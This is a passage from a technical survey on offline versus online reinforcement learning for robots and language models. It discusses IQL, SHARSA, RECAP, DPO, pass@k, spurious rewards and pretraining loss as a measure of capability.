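where the weight w is τ if Q(s, a) is above V(s) and 1 − τ if it is below. When τ is 0.5, V(s) is the ordinary average. A higher τ makes it costlier to set V(s) too low than too high, so V(s) rises towards the best recorded value. If a state has three equally common recorded actions worth 0, 0.5 and 1, V(s) is 0.5 at τ = 0.5, about 0.86 at τ = 0.9 and about 0.99 at τ = 0.99.

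The method then trains Q on the target r + γV(s′), which contains no maximum over untried actions. Keeping V and Q separate also prevents lucky outcomes from inflating an action's value. An action that yields a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise is worth 0.5, but applying the lopsided weights directly to its outcomes at τ = 0.9 would value it at 0.9. Training Q with ordinary squared error averages over those outcomes first.

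Finally, the policy learns to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))). With β = 3, it would choose the best of the three actions above about 79% of the time. Kostrikov and colleagues found the largest gains in mazes where the agent had to join parts of several mediocre recordings into a better route. Simpler methods that evaluate only the recorded behaviour, then improve on it once, did badly in these mazes.

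The drawback of both methods is that if an untried action is the best one, a pessimistic learner will probably never discover it. Offline learning can combine good decisions from different parts of its data, but it has little basis for finding new ones.

### Why good coverage is not always enough

A dataset that covered everything would seem to solve the problem. One common measure of coverage, *concentrability*, compares how often any policy could visit a state and take an action with how often that pair appears in the data:

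C = max [probability under some policy at some step / share of the data]

If some policy has a 20% chance of being at a certain doorway at step 5, and the doorway makes up 1% of the data, C is at least 20. A low C means the data include everything an agent could easily reach.

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved that a low C is not enough for offline learning, even if the learner also has a short list of candidate value functions that includes the right one. Such a list would make ordinary supervised learning easy. They constructed a family of problems with two actions, two candidate functions and a C of at most 16, in which the amount of data any algorithm needs grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. A picture of 100 black-or-white pixels allows about 10³⁰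 states, whose cube root is about 10 billion.

The proof uses data that include states no policy could reach in the problem at hand, and these states create false correlations that the learner can't untangle. Real recordings come from actual behaviour, so Foster and colleagues also proved a result for data that some mixture of policies could have produced. In that case, the amount of data has to grow either with roughly the cube root of the number of states, or exponentially with C or the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ).

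These are worst-case results, and a household robot may never face a problem like the ones in the proofs. Stronger assumptions also restore the guarantees. One is that applying the learning update to any candidate function on the list gives another function on the list. Adding a single function can break this condition, so a larger network doesn't necessarily satisfy it better. The theorems show that broad data and a capable network aren't enough in general, but experiments have to determine whether they are enough in ordinary cases.

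### A billion recorded steps

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct experiment on scale in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*. They generated datasets of up to one billion steps for each simulated robot environment, about 1,000 times the usual size. In one task, a humanoid had to cross a giant maze. In two others, a robot arm had to solve versions of *Lights Out*, a puzzle in which pressing a button also changes neighbouring lights. In the hardest task, cube-octuple, the arm had to move eight cubes into place.

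Park and colleagues made the conditions unusually favourable. They gave the policies exact positions instead of camera images, described each goal in a convenient form, and removed test goals that might have required behaviour outside the range of the data. Scripted robots had collected the data by wandering through the maze, moving random cubes and pressing random buttons, and the standard methods could learn near-perfect policies from such data when there were fewer objects. Gaps in the data were therefore an unlikely explanation for any failure on the full tasks.

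None of four standard methods solved all four tasks, even with a billion steps. The methods were imitation, implicit Q-learning, contrastive learning and an actor-critic method (one that trains a policy alongside a Q-function) with an added imitation term. All four failed completely on cube-octuple, and their success rates on the other tasks often levelled off well below 100%. The researchers then trained the actor-critic method with networks of up to 591 million parameters, 35 times the original size, which took eight days. Larger networks improved results somewhat on some tasks, but the method still mastered none of the hardest ones. Changes to the architecture, learning rate, batch size and other settings did no better.

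Park and colleagues blame the horizon. With bootstrapping, each estimate relies on the estimate for the next step, so an error near the goal passes back through the whole chain and every link can add its own. If each link adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction and there is no discount, an estimate 4,096 steps from the goal is off by about 41. A learner can shorten the chain by adding up the actual rewards over n steps before it relies on an estimate:

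y = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ)

With n at 64, the same distance takes only 64 links, and the total error in this example falls to 0.64.

To test this explanation, the researchers built a simulated *combination lock*, a row of states with two possible actions in each. The right action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent loses a point at every step until it reaches the end, so it has to learn the right action for every state. They trained a one-step and a 64-step learner on locks with 256 to 4,096 states. The data covered all actions evenly, so there were no untried actions.

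As the locks got longer, the one-step learner's performance fell faster than the other learner's. Both learners matched their own targets about equally well, but the one-step learner's values were much further from the true ones, and the error grew with distance from the end. Larger networks and slower learning helped little or not at all. A learner can therefore go wrong over a long horizon even when its data show the result of every action.

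### Shorter chains with SHARSA

A long horizon also makes the policy harder to learn. In a maze, for example, a policy heading for a distant goal has to account for the whole layout before its first step. Park and colleagues' method, SHARSA, therefore splits the decision in two.

A high-level policy proposes several states that the robot might reach n steps later. It learns to do this by imitating the recordings, so its proposals resemble states that the recorded robots reached. A value function, trained with n-step targets, scores how useful each proposal would be for reaching the final goal, and the robot aims for the one with the highest score. A low-level policy, also trained by imitation, then chooses the movements that lead there. A variant called double SHARSA also scores several candidate actions at the lower level.

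SHARSA and its variant were the only methods with meaningful success on all four tasks. Different parts of the method helped on different tasks. Adding n-step targets to the actor-critic method greatly improved it on many tasks without enlarging the network. Splitting the policy helped on others and seemed necessary for any success on cube-octuple.

No method mastered all four tasks, and more data sometimes didn't help. SHARSA still relies on a chain of estimates, though a shorter one. The n-step target also assumes that the recorded actions within each stretch were nearly the best available, because it attributes everything that followed to the first action.

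*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a theoretical paper from January 2026, argues that shortening the horizon can destroy information that a learner needs to identify the best behaviour. For example, one recording might reach a junction quickly and leave it slowly, while another reaches it slowly and leaves quickly. A learner that treats each recording as a single long step cannot switch from one to the other at the junction, so it misses the route that is fast both before and after it.

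Other work from 2026 has solved some but not all of these tasks. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) compares 14 methods on large datasets like Park and colleagues'. The two newest in the table below, TRL and DCRL, use the triangle inequality, the rule that the shortest trip between two places is no longer than a trip with a stop on the way. A method can therefore estimate a long route by joining estimates for shorter ones. If it joins two equal halves each time, a route of 4,096 steps takes 12 rounds of joining.

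| Task (one goal each) | Steps in the dataset | Implicit Q-learning | n-step learning | SHARSA | TRL | DCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid in a giant maze | 1 billion | 2% | 78% | 35% | 94% | 96% |
| Lights Out, 4 × 5 buttons | 1 billion | 0% | 84% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Moving four cubes | 100 million | 63% | 9% | 77% | 0% | 25% |
| Moving eight cubes | 1 billion | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

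Some methods nearly solved the maze and the puzzle for these goals, so offline learning can sometimes work over a long horizon. But those methods did badly with four cubes, where SHARSA was best, and no method had any real success with eight. Each row covers only one goal, and a method may do better on others.

*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (October 2026) identifies another obstacle, this one in the policy itself. As the goal gets further away, the policy's choice of action depends less on which goal it is given. The paper also finds that SHARSA and two other methods for shortening the horizon do poorly on datasets of the standard size. Results from a billion simulated steps may therefore be a poor guide for a robotics laboratory with far less data.

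### Robots that practise after offline training

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company whose researchers include Levine, has combined offline learning with practice on real robots. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs movements. Its offline training used tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations on many kinds of robot. The researchers then adapted it separately to each task, such as folding laundry, assembling boxes or making espresso, and let it practise.

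Robots trained only by imitation often succeeded but were unreliable. *π∗0.6* (2025), Physical Intelligence's post accompanying the paper, attributes the unreliability to small mistakes that compound, the known weakness of behavioural cloning.

The training method, called RECAP, uses almost the same reward for every task:

- 0 at the final step if the attempt succeeded
- a large penalty at the final step if it failed
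- −1 at every other step

A person decides whether each attempt succeeded. For a successful attempt, the return from any moment is therefore minus the number of steps left. The value function learns to predict this return from the camera images and the instruction, and the advantage of a stretch of N steps is

A = (sum of the N rewards) + V(after) − V(before)

If the robot is predicted to need 400 more steps and the prediction falls to 330 after 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = 20, because the robot has made 20 steps more progress than expected. If the prediction falls only to 380, the advantage is −30. When the robot makes espresso, this calculation can trace a failed insertion to an earlier moment, when the robot gripped the coffee filter's handle at the wrong angle.

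Each action then gets the label "Advantage: positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The policy learns to imitate all the actions, good and bad, given their labels. When the robot works, its instructions always include the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that previously went better than expected.

RECAP avoids the two problems of offline Q-learning. It never estimates the value of an untried action, and its value function learns from complete recorded attempts instead of a chain of bootstrapped estimates. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this value function is in theory less optimal than a Q-function, because it evaluates past behaviour instead of the best possible behaviour. They chose it because it was simple and reliable. Repeated rounds of practice partly offset the disadvantage, since each round gives the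 value function better behaviour to evaluate.

In each round, the robot attempts the task, and an expert may take over by remote control to correct a mistake. The researchers label these corrections as positive, add everything to the dataset and retrain both networks from their pretrained versions. The method alternates between collecting data and learning offline. For T-shirts and shorts, one round was 300 attempts without corrections. For boxes, a round was 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with an expert ready to intervene.

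Adding practice more than doubled successful attempts per hour for espresso and varied laundry, compared with the model after offline training and demonstrations of the task. Failures fell by about half. The final model succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except varied laundry, and in one run it made espresso for 13 hours. For box assembly, the number of successes per hour fell after the first round of practice, then doubled in the second.

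Another test targeted a single recurring error. The researchers laid out a T-shirt in a way that often made the earlier model fold it wrongly, and counted a fold as a success only if the collar was centred and faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

The offline stage also helped. Training the offline-trained model further on demonstrations of a task gave better results than doing the same with a model trained only by imitation. In the July 2026 version of the paper, Amin and colleagues also tested training on demonstrations and corrections without the robot's unaided attempts. For T-shirts and shorts, this worked less well than using all three. How much each source helped depended on the task.

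These results are good evidence that practice improves a robot that has already learned from a large dataset, but weaker evidence that a static dataset could not have produced the same gains. Practice added data from the same setting in which the researchers then tested the robot, and removing the robot's own attempts also left less data to train on. Besides running the robot, the method still required people to judge each attempt, reset the scene and sometimes intervene, and each round used an average of about 200 hours of computing on an H100 graphics processor.

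### Fifteen minutes of practice on one movement

RECAP needs hundreds of attempts and retrains the whole model. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* described a faster method for small, precise movements, such as lining up a screwdriver with a tiny screw. The large model stays fixed during practice and condenses what it has computed about the scene into a short summary called an *RL token*. Two small networks receive this summary. One adjusts the movement the large model proposes, and the other estimates the value of the adjusted movement.

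The small networks can update hundreds of times a second on the robot itself, so the robot improves from one attempt to the next. Training also keeps the adjusted movement close to the large model's proposal unless the value estimates favour a change, which makes practice safer and quicker than starting from random movements. The robot also soon tries any movement that the estimates overrate, a test that the agent with the 1.4 estimate lacked.

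The method made the most precise part of four tasks up to three times faster. For plugging in an Ethernet cable, it needed 15 minutes of robot data, although the session took two hours including scene resets and other overhead. The median attempt took 228 time steps before practice and 66 afterwards, compared with 146 for a person operating the robot remotely. Half the robot's attempts were faster than any human demonstration in the dataset.

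An offline learner might have combined the fastest parts of several demonstrations and finished faster than any of them. But it could not have checked whether still faster movements would work, and contact between a plug and a socket is hard to predict from recordings of slower attempts. For this kind of refinement, a few minutes of practice probably take less effort than collecting a dataset broad enough to replace them. The result is weaker evidence about whether a robot needs practice to learn new tasks, because the large model could already perform the rest of each task.

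### A tandem test for robots

A tandem experiment on real robots would separate the benefit of acting from the benefit of having more data. Two policies would start from the same pretrained model. One would practise, and the other would train on the first one's recordings for the same length of time, using a method designed for offline learning. If both improved equally, a company could train a fleet of robots on recordings from a few of them. If the second fell behind, each policy would need to make and correct its own mistakes. Training a third policy on an equal amount of new human demonstrations from the same setting would show whether the robot's attempts add anything that more demonstrations would not.

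Park and colleagues tested only offline learners on the eight-cube task, but errors also build up along a chain of estimates in online learning. To test whether the static dataset is the obstacle, researchers could start an online learner from the same stored data and let it take the same number of steps, a billion, in its own attempts. If it solved the task, the static dataset would be the obstacle. If it also failed, the inability to act would not be the obstacle, and both kinds of learner would need a better way to handle long horizons.

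## Whether language models need fresh samples, and what training by reward adds

Fresh experience is much easier to collect for a language model than for a robot, but generating millions of attempts still takes a lot of computing. A developer who could train on stored comparisons alone would save most of it. Whether fresh attempts are worth the computing also depends on whether training by reward teaches a model new abilities or only makes it use the ones it already had more reliably.

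### Preference training without sampling

Training on human comparisons usually requires a reward model and new answers from the policy for it to score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without either. Their method, usually called DPO, starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which also appeared in the multiplication experiment on shared grading errors:

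π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here ρ is the starting policy, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers to prompt x add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. In the Bradley-Terry model, however, only the gap between two rewards matters. Two answers to the same prompt have the same Z(x), so it cancels. The gap between a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B is

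h = β log [π(A|x) / ρ(A|x)] − β log [π(B|x) / ρ(B|x)]

and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is σ(h) = 1/(1 + e^(−h)). DPO adjusts the policy to minimise −log σ(h), averaged over the stored comparisons.

Calculating this loss requires only the probabilities that two networks give to two stored answers, so the policy generates no text during training. Somebody still has to generate and compare the answers once, and Rafailov and colleagues recommend using answers from the starting policy. If the answers come from another model, they first train the starting policy to imitate the preferred ones, to reduce the mismatch between the two models.

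Each update raises the probability of A and lowers that of B, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Without this weighting, the model could degenerate. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO, and it matched or beat existing methods on summaries and short dialogues.

However, the loss can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely. Suppose the starting policy gives the preferred answer A and the rejected answer B a probability of 40% each, and gives the remaining 20% to a third answer, C, which nobody has judged. After training, A has fallen to 20%, B has fallen to 0.04% and C has risen to about 80%. The ratio for A is 0.5 and the ratio for B is 0.001, so with β at 0.1 the gap h is 0.1 × log 500, or about 0.62. The loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.43, although A is half as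 likely as before and the model now mostly writes C.

### Online and offline training on the same comparisons

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training with nearly everything else held fixed. Both versions used the same loss, a relative of DPO that aims for a set gap between the two answers. The offline version drew its pairs from a stored dataset. In the online version, the current policy generated each pair, and a preference model trained on the same stored comparisons picked the winner. The final evaluation used a separate, stronger preference model in place of human judges.

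The online version did better on all four datasets, which covered summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. It generally scored higher at the same KL divergence from the starting policy, and its best score was also higher, though the difference was smaller on two of the datasets. The result is more convincing because the researchers searched over many settings for the offline version and hardly tuned the online one. But they matched the two versions by KL divergence rather than by compute, and online training uses more compute.

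This result is less obvious than it looks, because the online policy gets no new human judgement. It gets only scores from a network trained on the comparisons that the offline policy already has. A robot, by contrast, learns real facts about the world when it acts, such as whether a cup falls over.

Tang and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. Neither the greater variety of the online data nor poor answers in the stored data convincingly explained it, and neither larger policies nor a different type of loss closed it. Used as classifiers, the offline policies identified the preferred answer in a stored pair more accurately than the online ones, but they wrote worse answers. This can happen because a policy can rank A above B with great confidence and still write C, as in the earlier example.

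Offline training did improve when the stored answers resembled what the starting policy would write. All these experiments used T5 models, which were far from the state of the art even in 2024, so the size of the gap in a current model is unknown.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* PPO beat DPO in all their tests, from dialogue to competition programming, once they tuned it with large batches and a few other adjustments. They also proved that DPO can produce policies that favour answers missing from the data, as in the example above. Repeating DPO with newly generated and labelled answers reduced the problem, but the method is then no longer offline.

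### Coverage, and the detour through a reward model

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) explain the weakness in terms of data coverage. To guarantee a good result, an offline method such as DPO needs data that cover every answer any policy might give, while an online method needs data that cover only the answers of policies close to the starting one. The online method needs less coverage because its KL penalty is calculated on what the policy writes. In the example, about 80% of fresh samples would be answer C, so the penalty would reflect the drift at once, with a divergence of about 0.97.

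Song and colleagues turned this into a hybrid method that applies the DPO loss to stored comparisons and estimates the KL penalty from fresh answers. The fresh answers need no labels or reward model. The hybrid did better than plain DPO on summaries and chat.

Their account is compatible with Tang and colleagues' finding that coverage did not explain the gap. Tang and colleagues asked whether the online data did better because it was more diverse, while the theory concerns whether the data include what this particular policy is about to write. Even a very diverse dataset can lack that. The theory also fits well with the benefit of stored answers close to the starting policy.

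Coverage still doesn't explain how a reward model can help. A reward model learned from comparisons can lose information but can't add any, so in principle training the policy directly on the comparisons should work at least as well. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) attribute the benefit to judging often being simpler than writing. A fairly simple network can learn from limited data to recognise a good summary, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are best according to some simple judge. DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons for odd reasons and behave badly elsewhere.

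If this account is right, the detour should have no advantage when writing an answer is as easy as judging one. Swamy and colleagues tested this by asking for summaries of only two words, and online training indeed stopped helping. The experiment is small, but it suggests that stored comparisons might be enough for short answers, fixed formats and choices among a few options. Long proofs and programs are at the other extreme, because checking them is far easier than writing them.

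### Mixing old attempts with new ones

Training on checkable rewards usually discards the model's attempts after one or a few updates. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that stored solutions become outdated because, as the model changes, it would no longer write the earlier steps they build on.

Its remedy is to store a *model* instead of its solutions. The researchers first train one copy of a base model with checkable rewards, then start again from the same base model and use the first copy as an adviser. The new policy writes 15 of the 16 attempts in each group alone. In the last attempt, the adviser checks each token y by calculating

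δ = log π(y) − log π_adviser(y)

If the policy gave its chosen word a probability of 60% and the adviser gives it 3%, δ is log 20, or about 3. When δ exceeds a threshold, the adviser picks the word instead, and the policy continues from there. Training uses an advised attempt only if its final answer is right, and the advice stops after 60 steps. Two Qwen models trained this way needed less exploration and reached higher accuracy than with an ordinary method. The saving does not account for training the adviser, so the method makes most sense for a developer who already has one.

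Distillation from on-policy samples takes the idea further. In ordinary distillation, a small model imitates answers written by a stronger teacher, and its mistakes compound as in behavioural cloning. In the on-policy version, the small model writes the answer and the teacher scores every token. If the small model gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gave it 5%, the token's score is log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3. This method still needs fresh samples, but nobody has to write or learn a reward, because the teacher's probabilities serve as one. The small model also gets a signal at every token instead of at most one bit at the end, which removes much of the inefficiency that LeCun and the Oxford essay describe.

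In the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. Both runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME contest. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in about 1,800. But distillation needs a teacher that is already better than the student, so the strongest teacher must be trained another way.

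For language models, fresh samples help even when the judgements behind the reward are old, although a stored dataset can provide part of the benefit at less expense. A tandem experiment like Ostrovski and colleagues' would show how much depends on a model writing its own attempts. One copy of a current model would practise with a fixed grader, a second would train on the first copy's attempts and grades in the same order, and a third would train on stored attempts from an older model. If the second copy did as well as the first, developers could reuse one run's attempts for a family of models. If it did worse, variety and freshness would not explain the gap, because both copies would have seen the same data. Each copy should also get the same amount of computing, a control that Tang and colleagues did not attempt.

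### The pass@k test

The formula behind DPO describes training that only filters out rejected answers. Li and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier findings that training by reward sharpens abilities the base model already has without adding new ones.

Researchers usually test the claim with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

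pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has one easy problem and one hard one. The base model solves the easy problem in 30% of attempts and the hard one in 1%. Training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero.

| Attempts allowed | Base model: easy, hard | Base model: average | Trained model: average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30%, 1% | 15.5% | 45% |
| 8 | 94%, 8% | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 100%, 92% | 96% | 50% |

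The trained model is nearly three times as good as the base model with one attempt, but much worse with 256. It is the better choice for a user who wants one answer, though a researcher who wants to know which problems a model can solve at all would prefer the base model.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. Across several model families, and in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models scored higher at small k, but the base models overtook them at large k. The base models also already gave a reasonable probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. Results varied little across six reinforcement learning algorithms. Distillation from a stronger model, however, allowed the student to solve problems that its base model could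 not. The Qwen3 figures agree with this. With 64 attempts, the model's AIME score was 90.0% both before and after reinforcement learning, and 93.3% after on-policy distillation.

When k is large, a correct answer may be a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23% chance of finding the right one in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore inspected the reasoning behind rare successes by hand, and found valid solutions to most of the hardest problems they checked. Lucky guesses are also unlikely to pass their programming tests.

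The multiplication experiment may help explain why training might lose rare solutions, which a perfect filter would keep. Li and colleagues show that when two answers earn the same reward, ordinary updates favour the one already more common. Shared weights also suppress answers that are rewarded on only a few problems, so a rare method that solves a handful of hard problems could fade just as the scattered grading errors did. Their experiment concerned wrong answers in a tiny network, so this is an extrapolation.

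### Longer training, and what counts as new

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) replied that earlier studies had stopped training too soon. In *ProRL*, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles. They kept a KL penalty but periodically reset its reference point to the current policy, so that the model could move further from its starting point.

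The trained model beat its starting point even at large k on many tasks, and it solved some kinds of puzzle that the starting model never solved. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics problems that the starting model already handled well, training shrank the range the model could solve, much as Yue and colleagues had found. The two results are therefore compatible, because training on an unfamiliar kind of task can extend what a model solves, while further training on a familiar kind tends to narrow it.

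Two details weaken the case for new abilities. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it was not a true base model. And a model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1%, so a score of zero doesn't prove that it can never succeed.

No finite test can fully settle whether training by reward creates abilities or surfaces ones the base model already had, because a language model gives every possible text some probability. Suppose the base model gives each correct next token in a 1,000-token proof a probability of 0.9. It then writes this exact proof with a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. If training raises each token's probability to 0.999, the chance becomes 37%. The base model was already likely to get each step right, yet no one would ever have seen it write the whole proof. Many different proofs would usually be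 acceptable, so the real odds are better, but the calculation shows why the distinction is partly a matter of words. It is more useful to ask how many attempts the base model would need to find a proof.

### Carrying a skill over, and keeping the old ones

Pass@k measures performance on the kind of task the model practised. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) instead tested models after changing the rules. In one task, a model learned a card game in which it combines four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a second task, the model followed directions through a city, given as compass directions in training and as "left" and "right" in the test.

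| Task under new rules | Before further training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| City directions, per step | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

Imitation destroyed almost all of the model's ability to follow the new directions, while training by reward improved it. But the model needed some imitation first, because without it the answers were too badly formatted for the grader to score. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) object in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that much of the damage comes from repeating one fixed set of instructions. With varied instructions and worked reasoning to copy, imitation generalised far better. So imitation's poor result may be due less to the method itself than to the narrow examples people tend to use.

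A model trained by imitation best learns what is visible in its examples. A human repair to faulty code shows how large the change is, but not why it works. When Damani and colleagues trained a model to copy such repairs, it learned to make small changes but did not become reliable at fixing the bug.

Training by reward also seems to damage other skills less than imitation does. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) suggests that this is because there are usually many ways to do a new task well, and a policy that learns from its own samples tends to end up with one close to its starting point. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly in its usual style 30% of the time and in another style 1% of the time. Filtering out the wrong answers gives a perfect score and keeps the two styles in the same proportion, at a KL divergence from the original model of log(1/0.31),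 or about 1.2. Imitating a textbook that uses only the second style gives the same score at a divergence of log(1/0.01), or about 4.6.

In their experiments, this divergence, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot of its old tasks. Once they accounted for the divergence, the training method mattered little. In a small test with handwritten digits, they built imitation examples that were as close as possible to the starting model, and a network trained on these forgot less than one trained by reinforcement learning. The protection therefore comes from staying close to the starting model, and sampling from the current policy is a convenient way to do that.

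### Gains without a meaningful reward

A model can also improve for reasons unrelated to what the reward measures. In the experiment described earlier in the discussion of faulty graders, Qwen 2.5 Math 7B gained most of the usual improvement from random rewards. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which reported the experiment, traces much of the gain to the model's habit of working through mathematics problems by writing Python code, even when it can't run the code. The model is more accurate when it does this, and it did so in about two thirds of its answers before training and more than 90% after.

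Shao and colleagues attribute the strengthening effect of random rewards to the clipping in GRPO, since random rewards should otherwise cancel out on average. With the usual limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before the incentive to raise it further stops. A token at 90% never reaches the limit, because 1.2 × 90% is more than 100%. Clipping can therefore limit gains for rare habits while leaving gains for common habits intact. When the researchers removed the clipping, random rewards no longer helped reliably.

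Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also suspected memorization. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, they gave the same Qwen model the first 60% of each question from a popular test, and it completed 54.6% of the questions word for word. It completed none from a newer test. When they trained the model on freshly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards improved its performance.

These are the clearest cases of surfacing, since a model cannot learn mathematics from random rewards. They also cast doubt on much other research, because many studies, including the one with the adviser, use Qwen models. A convincing experiment on new abilities needs a comparison run with random rewards, problems written after the base model's training data was collected, and more than one family of models.

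### What a measure of prediction misses

In late 2026, two companies published figures relevant to the same question for much larger models. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released OpenAI's record of how well its base models predict unseen text, and argued that other techniques are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from learning to predict. The measure is *log-perplexity*, also called pretraining loss. It is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A loss of 0.904 means a typical probability of about 40%, and 0.761 means about 47%.

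Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this number does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives the figures behind the reply. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Losses can be compared only between models from the same company.

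| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss hardly changed, but the score rose by 22 points. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of this gain to reinforcement learning. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, OpenAI scaled up pretraining by another factor of ten for GPT-4.5, which scored only 10 points more than GPT-4o. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from what happened after pretraining.

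That is strong evidence that something after pretraining matters a great deal, but post-training includes more than reinforcement learning. Developers also use imitation at this stage, and o1 and o3 use far more computation on each answer than GPT-4o does. Training by reward makes long reasoning useful, so it isn't easy to separate the effect of that training from the effect of the extra computation.

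The loss is also an imperfect measure of a base model. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z, whose perplexity would be infinite however capable it was. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports a more practical case from Kaplan, in which a developer changes its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as good. OpenAI measured its models on a small amount of held-out data from its own code. Mowshowitz mentions a worry that changes in how the models split text into tokens distort the early part of the curve.

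Ivanov estimated how much of the recent progress came from outside pretraining. Using 19 open-weight reasoning models, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, he fitted a linear regression that predicts the capability score from the base model's loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress came from outside pretraining, with a margin of error from 35 to 75%. The result was similar whether he measured loss on code or on web pages. But the release date reflects everything else that changed over the 18 months studied, including distillation from stronger models, and Ivanov doubts that the split would apply to the leading closed models.

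Two Epoch AI analyses also support this, though not conclusively. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress on Epoch AI's index became 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes the acceleration in three of four measures to reasoning models. April 2024 is a little early for that explanation, since OpenAI released o1 only in September 2024.

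### Proofs of open problems

AI systems solved several long-open mathematical problems in 2026. No proofs existed for them to memorise, so these results rule out the simplest kind of surfacing, in which training by reward only makes a model reproduce text from its training data. The subtler kind remains possible, because a new proof can consist of steps that were each fairly likely under the base model.

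The timing of recent results in mathematics suggests that better prediction contributed a lot to them. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki links the start of "groundbreaking results in mathematics" to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. Reasoning models trained by reward had existed for about two years by then, but OpenAI's base models had just begun to improve quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate for the evaluation organisation METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Capability scores have not accelerated by nearly as much, so a given drop in loss does not always bring the same gain in ability.

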